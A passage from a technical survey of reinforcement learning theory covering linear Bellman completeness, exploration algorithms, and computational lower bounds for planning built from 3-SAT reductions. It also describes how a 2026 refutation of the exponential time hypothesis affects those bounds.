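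When transitions are random, one observed path from a state-action pair may stay within frozen states while other paths from the same pair leave them. A later policy change could then affect those other paths and make the recorded reward outdated. Ke and colleagues leave this case open.

### Value iteration with closed features

Linear Bellman completeness makes the target of each fit in value iteration exactly linear, just as q^π-realizability does for policy iteration. The value iteration target is linear even if the prediction for the next stage is a poor estimate of q*, so errors from different stages add up instead of multiplying.

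The version of least-squares value iteration described earlier cuts off its predictions at −H and H. Under completeness, the planner has to omit this step because cutting off a linear function generally makes it nonlinear. The step is also no longer necessary, since the predictions stay close to q* without it. With d = 50, H = 10 and a target loss of 1, the averages must be accurate to about 0.0009. This takes about 2 × 10¹² queries for a 99 percent chance of success, instead of 10²⁷.

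This calculation assumes that the planner can sample any informative pair directly. An online learner first has to find policies that lead to such pairs, which makes completeness difficult to use.

### Exploration bonuses and linear MDPs

A common way to explore is to add a bonus to each action's predicted value and choose the action with the highest total. The bonus is proportional to √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the data so far, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. It is large when φ points in a direction with little data, so the agent tends to choose actions that have high predicted values or unfamiliar features.

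For this to work over several stages, the bonus has to pass through dynamic programming along with the prediction. This can fail under completeness. In a small example, the first stage has three state-action pairs with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). The pairs give no reward and lead to states x, y and z respectively. Each of these states has one action with a single feature, which is 1 in x, −1 in y and 0 in z.

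A linear function with weight θ gives x, y and z the values θ, −θ and 0. One step earlier, the weights (θ, −θ) reproduce these values exactly, so completeness holds. But without data at the second stage, the bonus is proportional to the size of the feature, which is 1 in x and y and 0 in z. A linear function that is 1 for the first two pairs must also be 1 for the third, but the correct value there is 0. The bonus is therefore not linear one step earlier, and the fit is misspecified again.

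In a linear MDP with the same first-stage features, the third pair would have to lead to x or y with probability 1/2 each, so its expected bonus would be 1, as linearity requires. In a linear MDP, the expected value of any function of the next state is linear in the features, even if the function is a maximum with a bonus inside it.

Jin and colleagues used this property in 2020 to analyze an online algorithm, LSVI-UCB. Before each episode, it runs least-squares value iteration on all data so far, adding a bonus at each stage. Yin and colleagues report that its regret after T steps is of order √(d³H³T). Computing the predictions takes polynomial time if the algorithm can find the best action in a given state. So in linear MDPs, the number of interactions and the running time are both polynomial, even with random transitions and no simulator.

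Weisz and colleagues prove that even in linear MDPs, a planner with global access and exact features can need on the order of d²/(δ²(1 − γ)³) queries to achieve a loss of δ, where d is the feature dimension.

### Efficient exploration under completeness

In 2020, Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues published ELEANOR, an algorithm that needs only polynomially many episodes to learn under completeness. It chooses, from the weight vectors that are still plausible, those that predict the highest value at the start of an episode. However, finding these weights is a nonconvex optimisation problem with no known efficient solution.

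The known efficient algorithms each need a further condition. Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026), in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*, describe the earlier ones. The first, by Zanette and co-authors, requires that some policy reaches every direction in feature space with its average features. Golowich and Moitra (2024) removed this requirement by designing bonuses that do stay linear under dynamic programming. Their algorithm allows random transitions, but its number of samples and running time are of order

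poly(d, H, 1/δ)^O(A).

This is polynomial only if the number of actions A is a small constant. The analysis also assumes that the weight vectors for q-functions have bounded length. This restricts the class, because the weights can grow a lot from stage to stage even when the values stay bounded.

Wu and colleagues (2024) studied deterministic transitions with random rewards and start states. Their algorithm explores by adding random noise to the weights only in directions that the collected data do not constrain. Unlike noise in all directions, this leaves predictions that the data already determine unchanged. The algorithm can handle many actions, but it needs a subroutine that maximizes ⟨φ(s, a), θ⟩ over all states and actions, which can be infeasible when the state space is large.

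Mhammedi and colleagues remove this requirement in the same setting. Their algorithm only has to find the best action in one given state, which it can do by trying every action if there are few. The number of episodes and the running time are then polynomial in d, H, A and 1/δ. If a subroutine finds the best action instead, the bounds do not depend on A.

The algorithm first explores one stage at a time. For each stage, it keeps a subspace of feature directions that it can already reach. It then takes a direction θ outside this subspace and plans as if the only reward were ⟨φ(s, a), θ⟩ at that stage. This artificial reward has no noise because the algorithm computes it. Since transitions are also deterministic, least squares recovers the values exactly in all directions covered by the earlier data. The resulting policy maximizes ⟨φ(s, a), θ⟩ at that stage, and a second policy minimizes it.

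Next, the algorithm runs both policies many times. If their features leave the known subspace often enough, the algorithm adds one dimension to the subspace, which can happen at most d times. If this happens for none of the remaining directions, no other policy's features can leave the subspace often either.

Because start states are random, the algorithm also has to ensure that a moderate number of episodes covers the directions it will meet later. Among n + 1 independent draws of a random vector in d dimensions, at most d can lie outside the span of all the others, since such vectors are linearly independent. By symmetry, the chance that a new vector lies outside the span of n earlier ones is at most d/(n + 1). With d = 50, this chance is at most 1 percent after 4,999 vectors.

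In the second phase, the algorithm estimates the weights of the immediate rewards, then plans as if the estimated rewards were exact. Noisy data are enough to estimate these weights because they have bounded length by assumption. The q-function weights can still be very large, but the algorithm only has to compute them from noiseless targets.

The polynomial is large, since a single test for new directions uses on the order of d⁶H⁶/δ² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. For d = H = 10 and δ = 1, that is 10¹² episodes before constants. The guarantee also requires completeness to hold exactly. As of July 2026, Mhammedi and colleagues knew of no efficient online algorithm under completeness for problems with random transitions and many actions.

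### What one extra feature can do

Both efficient algorithms from 2026 need deterministic transitions, but adding features affects them differently. Suppose two start actions have identical features and lead to states x and y. Each state has a single action, with the same feature and reward in both. Any linear function has equal values in x and y, so completeness holds. There are also no choices after the first step, and every policy has linear action-values.

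Adding a feature that is 1 in x and 0 everywhere else breaks completeness, although the process has not changed. The function equal to this feature has different values in x and y, so one step of dynamic programming gives different values to the two start actions. Their features are still identical, so no linear function can match those values. The action-values of every policy, including q*, remain linear.

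Frozen Policy Iteration therefore still works after this change, but the guarantee of Mhammedi and colleagues no longer applies. Ke and colleagues consider this a serious practical drawback of completeness, because practitioners often represent value functions with neural networks that have billions of parameters, and selecting exactly the right features may be infeasible.

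## Turning satisfiability into planning

TensorPlan and BiLin-UCB need only polynomially many queries, but both have to find weights that satisfy nonlinear conditions, and this search can take exponential time. In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022) proved a computational limit on all planners for MDPs with deterministic transitions, two actions, random rewards, a horizon of order d, and v* and q* both linear in d features. Unless NP = RP, which is widely conjectured to be false, no randomized algorithm that runs in time polynomial in d finds a policy within 1/4 of the optimum in all these MDPs with probability at least 9/10.

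If the rewards were also deterministic, optimistic constraint propagation would solve these MDPs in polynomial time. With random rewards, a polynomial number of queries is still enough, but a planner that also ran in polynomial time would give a fast randomized algorithm for satisfiability.

### Satisfiability and randomized algorithms

A 3-SAT problem has v variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". Each clause contains three variables or their negations and holds if at least one of the three is true. The task is to decide whether some assignment of values to the variables makes every clause hold. Checking one assignment is quick, but there are 2^v of them.

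NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For 3-SAT, the proof is a satisfying assignment. 3-SAT is also NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP.

RP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which some randomized polynomial-time algorithm always answers "no" when that is correct, and answers "yes" with probability at least 1/2 when that is correct. Running the algorithm twenty times independently reduces the chance of missing a "yes" to less than one in a million. If NP = RP, randomized algorithms could therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, almost without error.

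The proof uses formulas that have either no satisfying assignment or exactly one. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved in the 1980s that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm for even these formulas would imply NP = RP. Their method adds random constraints to an arbitrary formula with v variables. Each constraint requires an even number of the variables in a random subset to be true, which removes about half of the satisfying assignments. With the right number of constraints, exactly one assignment remains with a reasonable probability. The right number is unknown, but there are only about v possibilities to try. The constraints never create solutions, so an unsatisfiable formula stays unsatisfiable.

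### From a formula to an MDP

Let w* be the unique satisfying assignment, written as a list of v numbers that are 1 for true and −1 for false. The secret is therefore a corner of a hypercube, as in the hypercube MDPs. The new MDP is a tree in which each state has an assignment w and a depth l, the number of actions taken so far. In the start state, the depth is 0 and every variable is false.

In a state whose assignment does not satisfy the formula, the agent gets the first clause that w violates. It has three actions, each of which flips one of the variables in this clause. The episode ends when the agent reaches w* or depth H. It then pays a reward of 1 with probability

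g(l, w) = (1 − (l + dist(w, w*))/(H + v))^r

and otherwise 0, where dist(w, w*) is the number of variables on which w and w* differ. All earlier rewards are zero. The exponent r is a whole number of at least 2, and H = v^r. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, all rewards are zero.

Three actions are enough here, whereas the hypercube MDPs have one action for each coordinate. The current assignment w violates the clause and w* satisfies it, so they differ on at least one of the clause's three variables. At least one of the three actions therefore brings the agent closer to w*.

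### Why the optimal value equals g

Each action increases l by 1 and either decreases or increases the distance to w* by 1. The sum l + dist(w, w*) therefore stays the same after a correct flip and grows by 2 after a wrong one.

An agent that always makes a correct flip keeps the sum constant until the episode ends, at w* or at depth H, so its expected reward is g(l, w) at its starting state. No policy can do better, because the sum never decreases and g is smaller when the sum is larger. Hence v*(s) = g(l, w) in every state.

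*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the tree with a formula in four variables and seven clauses:

1. x₁ or x₂ or x₃
2. not x₁ or x₂ or x₃
3. not x₁ or x₃ or x₄
4. x₁ or x₂ or not x₃
5. not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃
6. not x₃ (written three times)
7. x₁ (written three times)

The last two clauses force x₃ to be false and x₁ to be true. Clause 2 then forces x₂ to be true, and clause 3 forces x₄ to be true. The only solution is w* = (1, 1, −1, 1).

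The start assignment (−1, −1, −1, −1) differs from w* in three places and violates clause 1, so the agent can flip x₁, x₂ or x₃. If it flips x₁, the first violated clause is clause 2. Flipping x₂ then leads to (1, 1, −1, −1), which violates clause 3, and flipping x₄ reaches the solution at depth 3.

For r = 2, the horizon is 4² = 16 and H + v = 20. The start state and every other state on this path have value (1 − 3/20)² = 0.7225. If the agent flips x₃ first, it is at depth 1 and distance 4, and the value falls to (1 − 5/20)² = 0.5625. The agent can still reach w*, but it cannot recover the reward lost through this mistake.

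The agent cannot tell from a single clause which of its three variables to flip. If only one choice is correct each time, an agent that chooses at random moves away from the solution twice as often as towards it.

### Why the optimal value is linear

The distance to the solution is linear in w*:

dist(w, w*) = (v − ⟨w, w*⟩)/2.

The optimal value is the r-th power of a linear function of w*, so it is a polynomial of degree r in the coordinates of w*. As in the hypercube MDPs, the weight vector θ* lists all products of up to r coordinates of the secret, and the features of a state are the coefficients of these products. There are

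1 + v + v² + … + v^r ≤ 2v^r

of them, and they depend only on w and l.

In the four-variable example, the value of the start state is

(0.9 − (w*₁ + w*₂ + w*₃ + w*₄)/40)².

Multiplying this out gives 21 features: 0.81 for the constant, −0.045 for each of the four coordinates and 1/1600 for each of the 16 ordered products of two coordinates. The coordinates of w* sum to 2, so the value is 0.81 − 0.09 + 0.0025 = 0.7225, as before.

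q* is also linear, as in the hypercube MDPs, because an action taken before the final state of an episode can have the same features as the state it leads to. In the final state, the reward does not depend on the action, so every action can have the features of that state.

The proof needs a unique solution at this step. If the formula had two satisfying assignments, the optimal value would depend on the distance to the closer one. The smaller of two distances is generally not a low-degree polynomial, so the value would no longer be linear in these features.

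### Running the planner without knowing the solution

Suppose a solver program uses a fast planner for these MDPs to solve a formula. The solver runs the planner and answers its queries. Transitions and features are easy to compute because they depend only on the current assignment, the depth and the first violated clause. If the planner queries a state that satisfies the formula, the solver can recognise this, and the distance in g is zero.

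The solver can compute every reward except those at depth H for assignments that do not satisfy the formula. The mean of these rewards depends on the distance to w*, which the solver does not know, so it always returns zero for them.

The planner is very unlikely to notice. At depth H, the mean reward is at most

(v/(H + v))^r ≤ v^(r − r²).

If the planner runs for at most v^(r²/4) steps, it can query at most that many rewards. For r of at least 2, the chance that any of them would have been 1 in the true MDP is at most v^(−r²/4). Unless this happens, the planner receives the same answers as in the true MDP and returns the same policy. Kane and colleagues conclude that, for large enough v, a planner that errs with probability 1/10 in the true MDP errs with probability at most 1/8 when it receives the solver's answers.

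With 100 variables and r = 8, for example, the mean reward at depth H is at most 10⁻¹¹². A planner that runs for 10³² steps receives such a reward with probability at most 10⁻⁸⁰.

The solver then follows the returned policy from the start state. The optimal value there is at least 1 − r · v^(1 − r), which is close to 1, while a policy that never reaches w* earns almost no reward. A policy within 1/4 of the optimum must therefore reach w*. The solver checks the assignment where the policy ends and answers "yes" only if it satisfies the formula, so it can never wrongly answer "yes" and its error is one-sided, as RP requires.

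The target of 1/4 could be any constant below 1. With 100 variables and r = 8, the horizon is 10¹⁶ steps, so an agent that takes 10¹⁴ steps to find the solution still earns about 0.92. The difficulty is therefore in finding w* at all, and accepting a somewhat slower route doesn't make the problem easier.

The rewards have to be random, as in the query lower bounds. If a query at depth H returned the mean reward itself, the solver could not replace that value with zero without changing what the planner learns.

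### Choosing the exponent

Increasing the exponent r raises the number of features, d, to about v^r, which gives the planner more time because its running time is polynomial in d. It also reduces the rewards at depth H to about v^(−r²), which makes them harder to detect. The second effect grows faster because r is squared, so for any fixed polynomial time bound, a large enough r makes the rewards too small to detect in time.

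Suppose the planner takes d^q steps for some fixed q of at least 1. Since d = 2v^r is at most v^(2r) for large v, the planner takes at most v^(2rq) steps. Setting r = 8q makes this bound equal to v^(r²/4), which is exactly the running time the argument allows. The solver takes up to about d steps to answer each query, so its total time is of order v^(8q + 16q²), which is polynomial in v because q is fixed.

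| Planner's running time | Exponent r | Features d | Mean reward at depth H, at most | Solver's running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 8 | 2v⁸ | v^(−56) | v^24 |
| d² | 16 | 2v^16 | v^(−240) | v^80 |
| d³ | 24 | 2v^24 | v^(−552) | v^168 |

A polynomial-time planner for these MDPs would therefore give a randomized polynomial-time algorithm for deciding the satisfiability of formulas with at most one solution. By the Valiant–Vazirani theorem, this would imply that NP equals RP.

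This reduction is informative only for very large MDPs. A solver that takes 2v^24 steps beats trying all 2^v assignments only when there are at least about 180 variables, where the MDP has about 2 × 10¹⁸ features. For a planner that takes d² steps, the corresponding numbers are roughly 770 variables and 3 × 10⁴⁶ features. The proof is not optimized to make these numbers small, and other hard examples may have far fewer features. But the theorem does not show that planning is slow with, say, a thousand features.

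### From three actions to two

To reduce the number of actions to two, Kane and colleagues split the choice between three variables into two steps. One action flips the third variable of the clause. The other leads to an intermediate state, where the agent chooses which of the first two to flip. Moving to the intermediate state does not change the assignment or the depth.

If at least one of the first two variables is wrong, the intermediate state has the same value as the state before it. If both are already right, the agent has to make a mistake there, which adds 2 to l + dist. The optimal value of the intermediate state is therefore

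(1 − (l + dist(w, w*) + 2b)/(H + v))^r,

where b is 1 if both variables are right and 0 otherwise.

In the example, the assignment (1, 1, −1, −1) at depth 2 violates clause 3, which contains x₁, x₃ and x₄. Only x₄ is wrong, and the agent can flip it directly. If the agent goes to the intermediate state instead, it has to flip x₁ or x₃, so the value falls from 0.7225 to 0.5625.

Splitting actions into binary choices usually makes the value nonlinear at the intermediate states, but here it still has a simple form. If i and j are the two variables, then

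b = (1 + w_i w*_i)(1 + w_j w*_j)/4,

which has degree 2 in w*. The value of an intermediate state is thus a polynomial of degree 2r, and at most 2v^(2r) features can represent it. The larger number of features gives the planner more time, so the proof now needs r = 12q instead of 8q. The solver's running time is still polynomial in v.

### Why few queries are enough

BiLin-UCB can plan in these MDPs with polynomially many queries, and so can TensorPlan, because there are only two actions. A simpler planner for this family shows what the computing time is spent on. This planner is easiest to describe with three actions.

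The planner can read the current assignment from the features, because the coefficient of w*_j has the same sign as w_j. It can find which variables the clause contains by querying the three actions and comparing the features before and after. Because the current assignment violates the clause, the planner can also work out which of those variables are negated. Each state it visits therefore gives it one complete clause of the formula.

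The planner keeps a list of the clauses it has seen and repeats two steps:

1. Compute an assignment u that satisfies all clauses on the list.
2. Start again from the first state and flip variables on which the current assignment differs from u, until a clause appears that is not on the list. Add this clause.

Whenever the planner encounters a known clause, it can move closer to u, because u satisfies that clause and the current assignment does not. If it reaches u and the episode does not end, u violates some clause, which must be new. Each round therefore either finds the solution or adds a clause. With v variables and m clauses, the planner needs at most 3(v + 1)(m + 1) queries. For 100 variables and 430 clauses, that is about 130,000 queries, whereas the MDP with r = 8 has 2 × 10¹⁶ features.

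In the four-variable example, the planner might first see clause 1 and guess (1, −1, −1, −1). There it sees clause 2 and guesses (1, 1, −1, −1), where it sees clause 3. Its next guess could be the solution, (1, 1, −1, 1), which it would reach after seeing only three of the seven clauses.

The second step takes little time, but the first is a satisfiability problem, which the planner solves internally to save queries. A planner with unlimited computing power can do this, and under global access it would not need to query at all, since the feature table already determines w*. A polynomial-time planner can read only a small part of that table, which has exponentially many entries.

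By contrast, the families behind the query lower bounds use the same feature table for every secret. Kane and colleagues point out that their features also do not depend directly on w*, but do depend on the formula. The information about w* is therefore available from the beginning, but in a form that is hard to use.

Complexity theorists call such a difference between information and computation a computational-statistical gap. A well-known example occurs in the problem of finding a large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. Kane and colleagues say theirs was the first such gap in reinforcement learning with function approximation. They suggest looking for further assumptions that would make the computation easy, such as an action gap. Their own MDPs have only tiny action gaps. With 100 variables and r = 8, a wrong flip at the start lowers the value by about 1.6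 × 10⁻¹⁵.

### A quasi-polynomial bound and its lost premise

NP ≠ RP rules out polynomial-time planners but would allow a running time only slightly above every polynomial. To get a stronger bound, Kane and colleagues used the randomized exponential time hypothesis. It states that, for some constant c > 0, no randomized algorithm can solve 3-SAT with v variables in time 2^(cv) with error probability 1/2. Under this hypothesis, they proved that no randomized algorithm can plan in the two-action MDPs in time

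d^(log d/(72 log log d)).

Such a bound is called quasi-polynomial. Its exponent grows with d, but so slowly that the bound stays far below an exponential in d.

The proof uses the same reduction but lets r grow with the formula, roughly as √v/log v, so log d is of order √v. The planner may take about v^(r²/4) steps before the rewards at depth H could help it. The logarithm of this number is of order v/log v, so the permitted running time is roughly exponential in (log d)²/log log d. Kane and Lovett identify this as the limitation of the construction, because after quasi-polynomially many episodes the planner has a good chance of learning something from the rewards at depth H.

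The growth is also slow numerically. In the three-action version, a formula with 10,000 variables gives r = 8 and d = 2 × 10³² features, and the permitted running time is 10⁶⁴, only about d².

The proof relies on a 2008 theorem by Chris Calabro and co-authors, which shows that if algorithms could solve formulas with at most one solution in time 2^(αv) for every α > 0, the same would hold for all 3-SAT formulas. The Valiant–Vazirani theorem is too weak for this argument because it would still allow formulas with a unique solution to take only 2^√v steps when general formulas take 2^v.

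In October 2026, however, the hypothesis turned out to be false. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gave a deterministic algorithm that, for every c > 0, runs in less than 2^(cv) time once v is large enough, with a proof formalized in Lean. OpenAI published a similar result at almost the same time, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that there was a simpler refutation by late November. These algorithms refute both the original exponential time hypothesis, which concerns deterministic algorithms, and the randomized version, because a deterministic algorithm is a randomized one that ignores its random numbers.

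The quasi-polynomial theorem is still a correct implication, but its premise is false, so it no longer establishes a lower bound. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes that the consequences people drew from the hypothesis may still be true, but they now need a different justification.

Part of the argument survives. The reduction shows that a planner as fast as the stated bound would solve formulas with at most one solution in time 2^(O(v/log v)). Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, apart from a polynomial factor, as

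2^(O(v · log log v/√(log v))),

which is slower. Such a planner would therefore still improve on that algorithm. Anyone willing to assume that these formulas take longer than 2^(O(v/log v)) gets the quasi-polynomial bound back, but this assumption has had much less scrutiny than the old hypothesis had.

So far, the refutation has had no practical effect on solving formulas. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is the same as exhaustive search for every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The refutation does affect other results about planning, because the stronger time bounds of Kane and Lovett assume the randomized hypothesis, as does *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (2025).

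### Which bounds depend on assumptions

The theorem based on NP ≠ RP is unaffected, because the new algorithms still take far more than polynomial time. Fortnow also stresses that they do not extend to all of NP. For example, they do not improve on known algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

Whether P equals NP was still open in late November 2026, and most computer scientists believe that the two differ, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). P is the class of problems that deterministic algorithms solve in polynomial time. It is contained in RP, so NP ≠ RP is at least as strong an assumption as P ≠ NP. A proof of P ≠ NP would not be enough for the planning theorem, because randomized algorithms might still solve every problem in NP quickly.

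The query lower bounds of Weisz and colleagues do not depend on any such assumption and would hold even if every problem in NP had a fast algorithm.

For the satisfiability MDPs, by contrast, the assumption is unavoidable. If NP = RP, a randomized algorithm could quickly find the assignment u in the first step of the clause-collecting planner, and the whole planner would run in polynomial time. An unconditional proof that these MDPs are hard would therefore prove that NP ≠ RP.

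## Exponential time lower bounds and the algorithms that nearly match them

In 2023, Kane and Lovett published a stronger version of the satisfiability MDPs with three actions. It again has deterministic transitions, random rewards, and v* and q* both linear in d features. Under the randomized exponential time hypothesis, which has since turned out to be false, they proved that no randomized algorithm finds a policy within 1/8 of the optimum with probability 9/10 in time

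exp(Õ(min(d^(1/4), H^(1/4)))).

The tilde stands for powers of log d and log H, which the proof has to divide the exponent by. A second theorem raises the bound to about exp(√H) when d is at least H^(log H). The reduction behind both theorems is still valid, and a slightly weaker assumption about 3-SAT gives the same bounds.

### Where the first reduction stops

In the earlier MDPs, an episode that reaches depth H without a solution gives a reward of 1 with probability at most v^(r − r²), where v is the number of variables and r is the exponent in the reward. There are about v^r features. For 100 variables and r = 2, there are about 10,000 features and the probability is at most 1 in 10,000. A planner that runs many millions of episodes will receive many of these rewards, which contain information about the solution w*. For example, final states with the same parent differ only in the last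 flip, and those whose last flip was correct give a reward slightly more often. The planner could then find wrong variables by comparing average rewards, and the solver program could no longer replace these rewards with zeros.

Increasing r does not solve this problem, because making the rewards exponentially rare in v adds so many features that a running time of e^v is only quasi-polynomial in d.

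If the payoff instead shrank exponentially with the number of steps and the remaining distance to w*, it would be tiny at depth H. But an exponential of the distance is not a low-degree polynomial in w*, so a moderate number of features could not represent the value. The hypercube game had the same problem, and Kane and Lovett address it in the same way, by splitting the episode into rounds.

### A search in rounds

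An episode has K rounds of v steps, so H = Kv, and the agent handles every variable exactly once per round. As long as some violated clause contains only variables the agent has not yet handled in that round, the agent gets such a clause and must flip one of its three variables. After that, it gets the remaining variables one at a time and may flip or keep each one.

The paper illustrates a round with five variables and these clauses:

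1. a or not b or c
2. c or d or e
3. a or d or e
4. a or not b or not c
5. a or not b or not e

At the start, only b is true, so clause 1 is violated. Suppose the agent flips c. It then gets clause 3 and flips e. Clauses 4 and 5 are now violated, but they contain c and e, which the agent has already flipped. It therefore decides about a, b and d one by one. Making a true satisfies the whole formula.

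The episode ends when the assignment satisfies more than a fraction 1 − κ of the clauses, for a small constant κ, or after the last round. It then pays 1 with a probability that is a product of penalties, one for each round. Suppose the agent is in round i. Let c be the product of the penalties from completed rounds and m the number of flips in this round. Let u be the number of wrong variables that it can still flip in this round, and e the number that it can no longer flip. If the agent corrects every variable as early as possible, its value is

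v*(s) = c · g_i(m + u) · g_{i+1}(e).

This is the formula from the hypercube game, except that the penalty function now depends on the round. With quadratic penalties, the formula has degree 4 in w*, so 2v⁴ features are enough to represent v* and q*.

When an episode ends in the middle of a round, the payoff is calculated as if the agent had gone on to correct the u variables in this round and the e variables in the next, so the formula also holds in final states. This rule removes the need for a unique solution. In the first reduction, if there had been a second solution, the value would have depended on whichever was nearer. Here w* can be any satisfying assignment, and an agent that ends at a different one receives a payoff based on its distance from w*.

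### Penalties that rise from round to round

The formula for v* is correct only if the agent never gains by postponing a correction. The hypercube game could use the same quadratic penalty in every round because that penalty favours putting flips into the round that has more of them, which was always the current round. In the new game, the agent can leave many wrong variables alone, so the next round may need more flips than the current one. The agent could then gain by waiting if the penalty were the same in every round.

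Kane and Lovett therefore make each flip slightly more expensive in every new round. They start from the exponential penalty exp(−c_i · x) for x flips in round i, with

c_i = 1/(v³ · (3 − i/K)).

The cost c_i rises from about 1/(3v³) in the first round to 1/(2v³) in the last. Moving a correction from round i to round i+1 multiplies the payoff by exp(c_i − c_{i+1}), which is less than 1 no matter how many flips each round already has.

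To keep the value a low-degree polynomial, they replace the exponential by the first three terms of its series:

g_i(x) = 1 − c_i x + (c_i x)²/2.

With K = αv³ rounds, for a constant α, correcting a variable now instead of in the next round gains on the order of 1/(αv⁶). The proof bounds the error from truncating the series by a term of order 1/v⁶. If α is small enough, the gain is larger than the error, so correcting early remains optimal.

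### Forced flips and formulas with a gap

Each penalty is very close to 1. With 100 variables, flipping all of them in the first round lowers the payoff by only about 0.003 percent. An agent that could go through every round without flipping anything would end with a payoff near 1, and could use the exact payoff probability to work out its distance from w*.

The c_i sum to about 0.4α over all rounds, so if the agent has to make k flips in every round, the probability of a reward at the end is at most about e^(−0.4αk). One forced flip per round would not be enough, because k has to grow in proportion to v.

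The violated clauses force these flips without harming a good agent because, as in the first reduction, at least one of the three possible flips is always correct. To guarantee many such flips, Kane and Lovett use a gap version of 3-SAT in which each variable occurs in at most b clauses, for some constant b, and either the formula is satisfiable or every assignment violates at least a fraction κ of the clauses.

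With at least v clauses, at least κv of them are violated at the start of each round, because otherwise the episode would have ended. Every flip uses up one variable and so removes at most b clauses from those the agent can still get. It therefore has to make at least κv/b flips per round, and the final reward has a probability of at most about

exp(−0.4ακv/b).

The episode has to end once few clauses are violated, because the forced flips would otherwise run out. This is why the gap is necessary. In an ordinary formula, an assignment that violates few clauses may be easy to find and does not show that the formula has a solution. In a gap formula, an assignment that satisfies more than a fraction 1 − κ of the clauses exists only if the formula is satisfiable, so the solver can answer "yes" and stop as soon as the planner finds one. Until then, the only rewards the solver cannot compute are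 those after the last round, which it replaces with zeros.

These gap formulas are almost as hard as general ones. A 2008 result by Dana Moshkovitz and Ran Raz implies that any 3-SAT formula of size n can be turned into a gap formula of size n times a power of log n. The reduction encodes a satisfying assignment as a longer proof, which a verifier checks by reading only two randomly chosen places. Each possible check becomes a few clauses. If the original formula has no solution, a constant fraction of the checks fail for every attempted proof. A 1991 construction by Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis then limits how often each variable occurs. The tilde in the theorem accounts for the extra power of log n.

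The constants κ and b come from these general theorems, and the paper does not estimate them. For example, if κ/b were 1/1000 and α were 1, the final rewards would become rarer than one in a trillion only at about 68,000 variables, which corresponds to 2 × 10¹⁹ features. As with the first reduction, the bound is informative only for very large MDPs.

### A shorter horizon with more features

For the final reward to be exponentially rare in v, the number of rounds times the fraction of reward lost per flip must be at least a constant. That fraction cannot be much more than 1/v, because an optimal agent may have to flip most of the variables in the first round, and with a larger loss per flip it would lose most of its reward. The game therefore needs at least on the order of v rounds, which makes H at least of order v².

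The second theorem uses this shortest horizon. With costs of order 1/v, three terms of the series are too inaccurate to keep early corrections optimal. Kane and Lovett take about 2 log v terms instead, which increases the number of features to about v^(4 log v). Since v is of order √H, a lower bound exponential in v is also exponential in √H, again up to logarithmic factors.

### What remains without the hypothesis

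The premise of both theorems no longer stands, but a weaker assumption is enough to recover their bounds, because the theorems already ignore logarithmic factors. Suppose that, for some fixed k, solving 3-SAT with n variables and about n clauses takes more than 2^(n/(log n)^k) steps. The reduction then gives the same two bounds, except that the tilde hides larger powers of the logarithm. OpenAI's algorithm from 2026 is too slow to contradict this assumption.

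Faster algorithms for 3-SAT would weaken the bounds gradually. If 3-SAT took only about 2^√n steps, planning would still take about exp(d^(1/8)) time in the first construction. A quasi-polynomial time planner would give a randomized quasi-polynomial algorithm for every problem in NP. Some problems where the agent sees only part of the state do have quasi-polynomial algorithms, so ruling out such algorithms here is informative.

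### Two planners with exponential running time

Kane and Lovett also give two algorithms for a constant number of actions, assuming the feature vectors and θ* have length at most 1. The faster of the two runs in time exp(Õ(min(d, √H))).

The first algorithm searches through possible weight vectors. If every estimate of q* is accurate to within δ/(2H), always taking the action with the highest estimate loses at most δ over the episode. The planner therefore covers the unit ball with a grid fine enough that some grid point gives estimates this accurate. It simulates each grid point's greedy policy many times and keeps the policy with the highest average reward. For d = 10, H = 10 and δ = 0.1, a standard bound gives about 10²⁶ grid points. Doubling d squares this number, while H enters the exponent only through its logarithm.

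The second algorithm, which Ruosong Wang suggested to them, combines tree search with extrapolation. It needs deterministic transitions and divides the episode into √H blocks of √H steps:

1. Starting from at most d state-action pairs, follow every possible action sequence to the end of the block. Among the pairs reached there, choose at most d whose features can represent all the others with coefficients between −1 and 1. Repeat this for every block.
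2. In the last block, estimate q* for the chosen pairs by sampling.
3. Go back one block. Use the linear features to extend the estimates at its end to all pairs reached there. For each chosen pair at its beginning, find the action sequence with the highest sum of rewards along the way and estimated value at the end.
4. Repeat step 3 until the start state.

Each extrapolation can multiply an error by d, but the planner extrapolates only √H times. It has to measure rewards to an accuracy of about (2d)^(−√H) · δ, which takes on the order of (2d)^(2√H)/δ² samples. Blocks of length √H balance the amount of searching against the growth of errors. For d = 50, three actions, 400 steps and δ near 1, the planner needs about 10⁸⁰ samples, and each block has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, action sequences from each starting pair. The full tree has about 10¹⁹¹ action sequences, and extrapolating after every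 step could multiply errors by as much as 50⁴⁰⁰.

The second lower bound nearly matches this algorithm's running time in terms of the horizon, but only when the number of features is very large. When d and H are of order v⁴, the lower bound is exponential in v, while the faster of the two algorithms takes time exponential in about v². Trying all 2^v assignments solves these MDPs in time exponential in d^(1/4), so a closer analysis of the same MDPs cannot raise the bound.

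Kane and Lovett leave open whether the √H bound holds when d is only polynomial in H. They also report that a modified proof gives a lower bound of exp(d) when H is exponential in d, in which case even one full-length episode takes exponentially many steps. It is also open whether the exp(d) bound holds for a polynomial horizon.

### Values that are linear for only some policies

Planning with a simulator and few actions takes polynomial time if the action-values of every policy are linear. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability*, a paper from October 2025, assumes linearity only for the policies in a given class. The planner has global access to the simulator and only has to do nearly as well as the best policy in that class.

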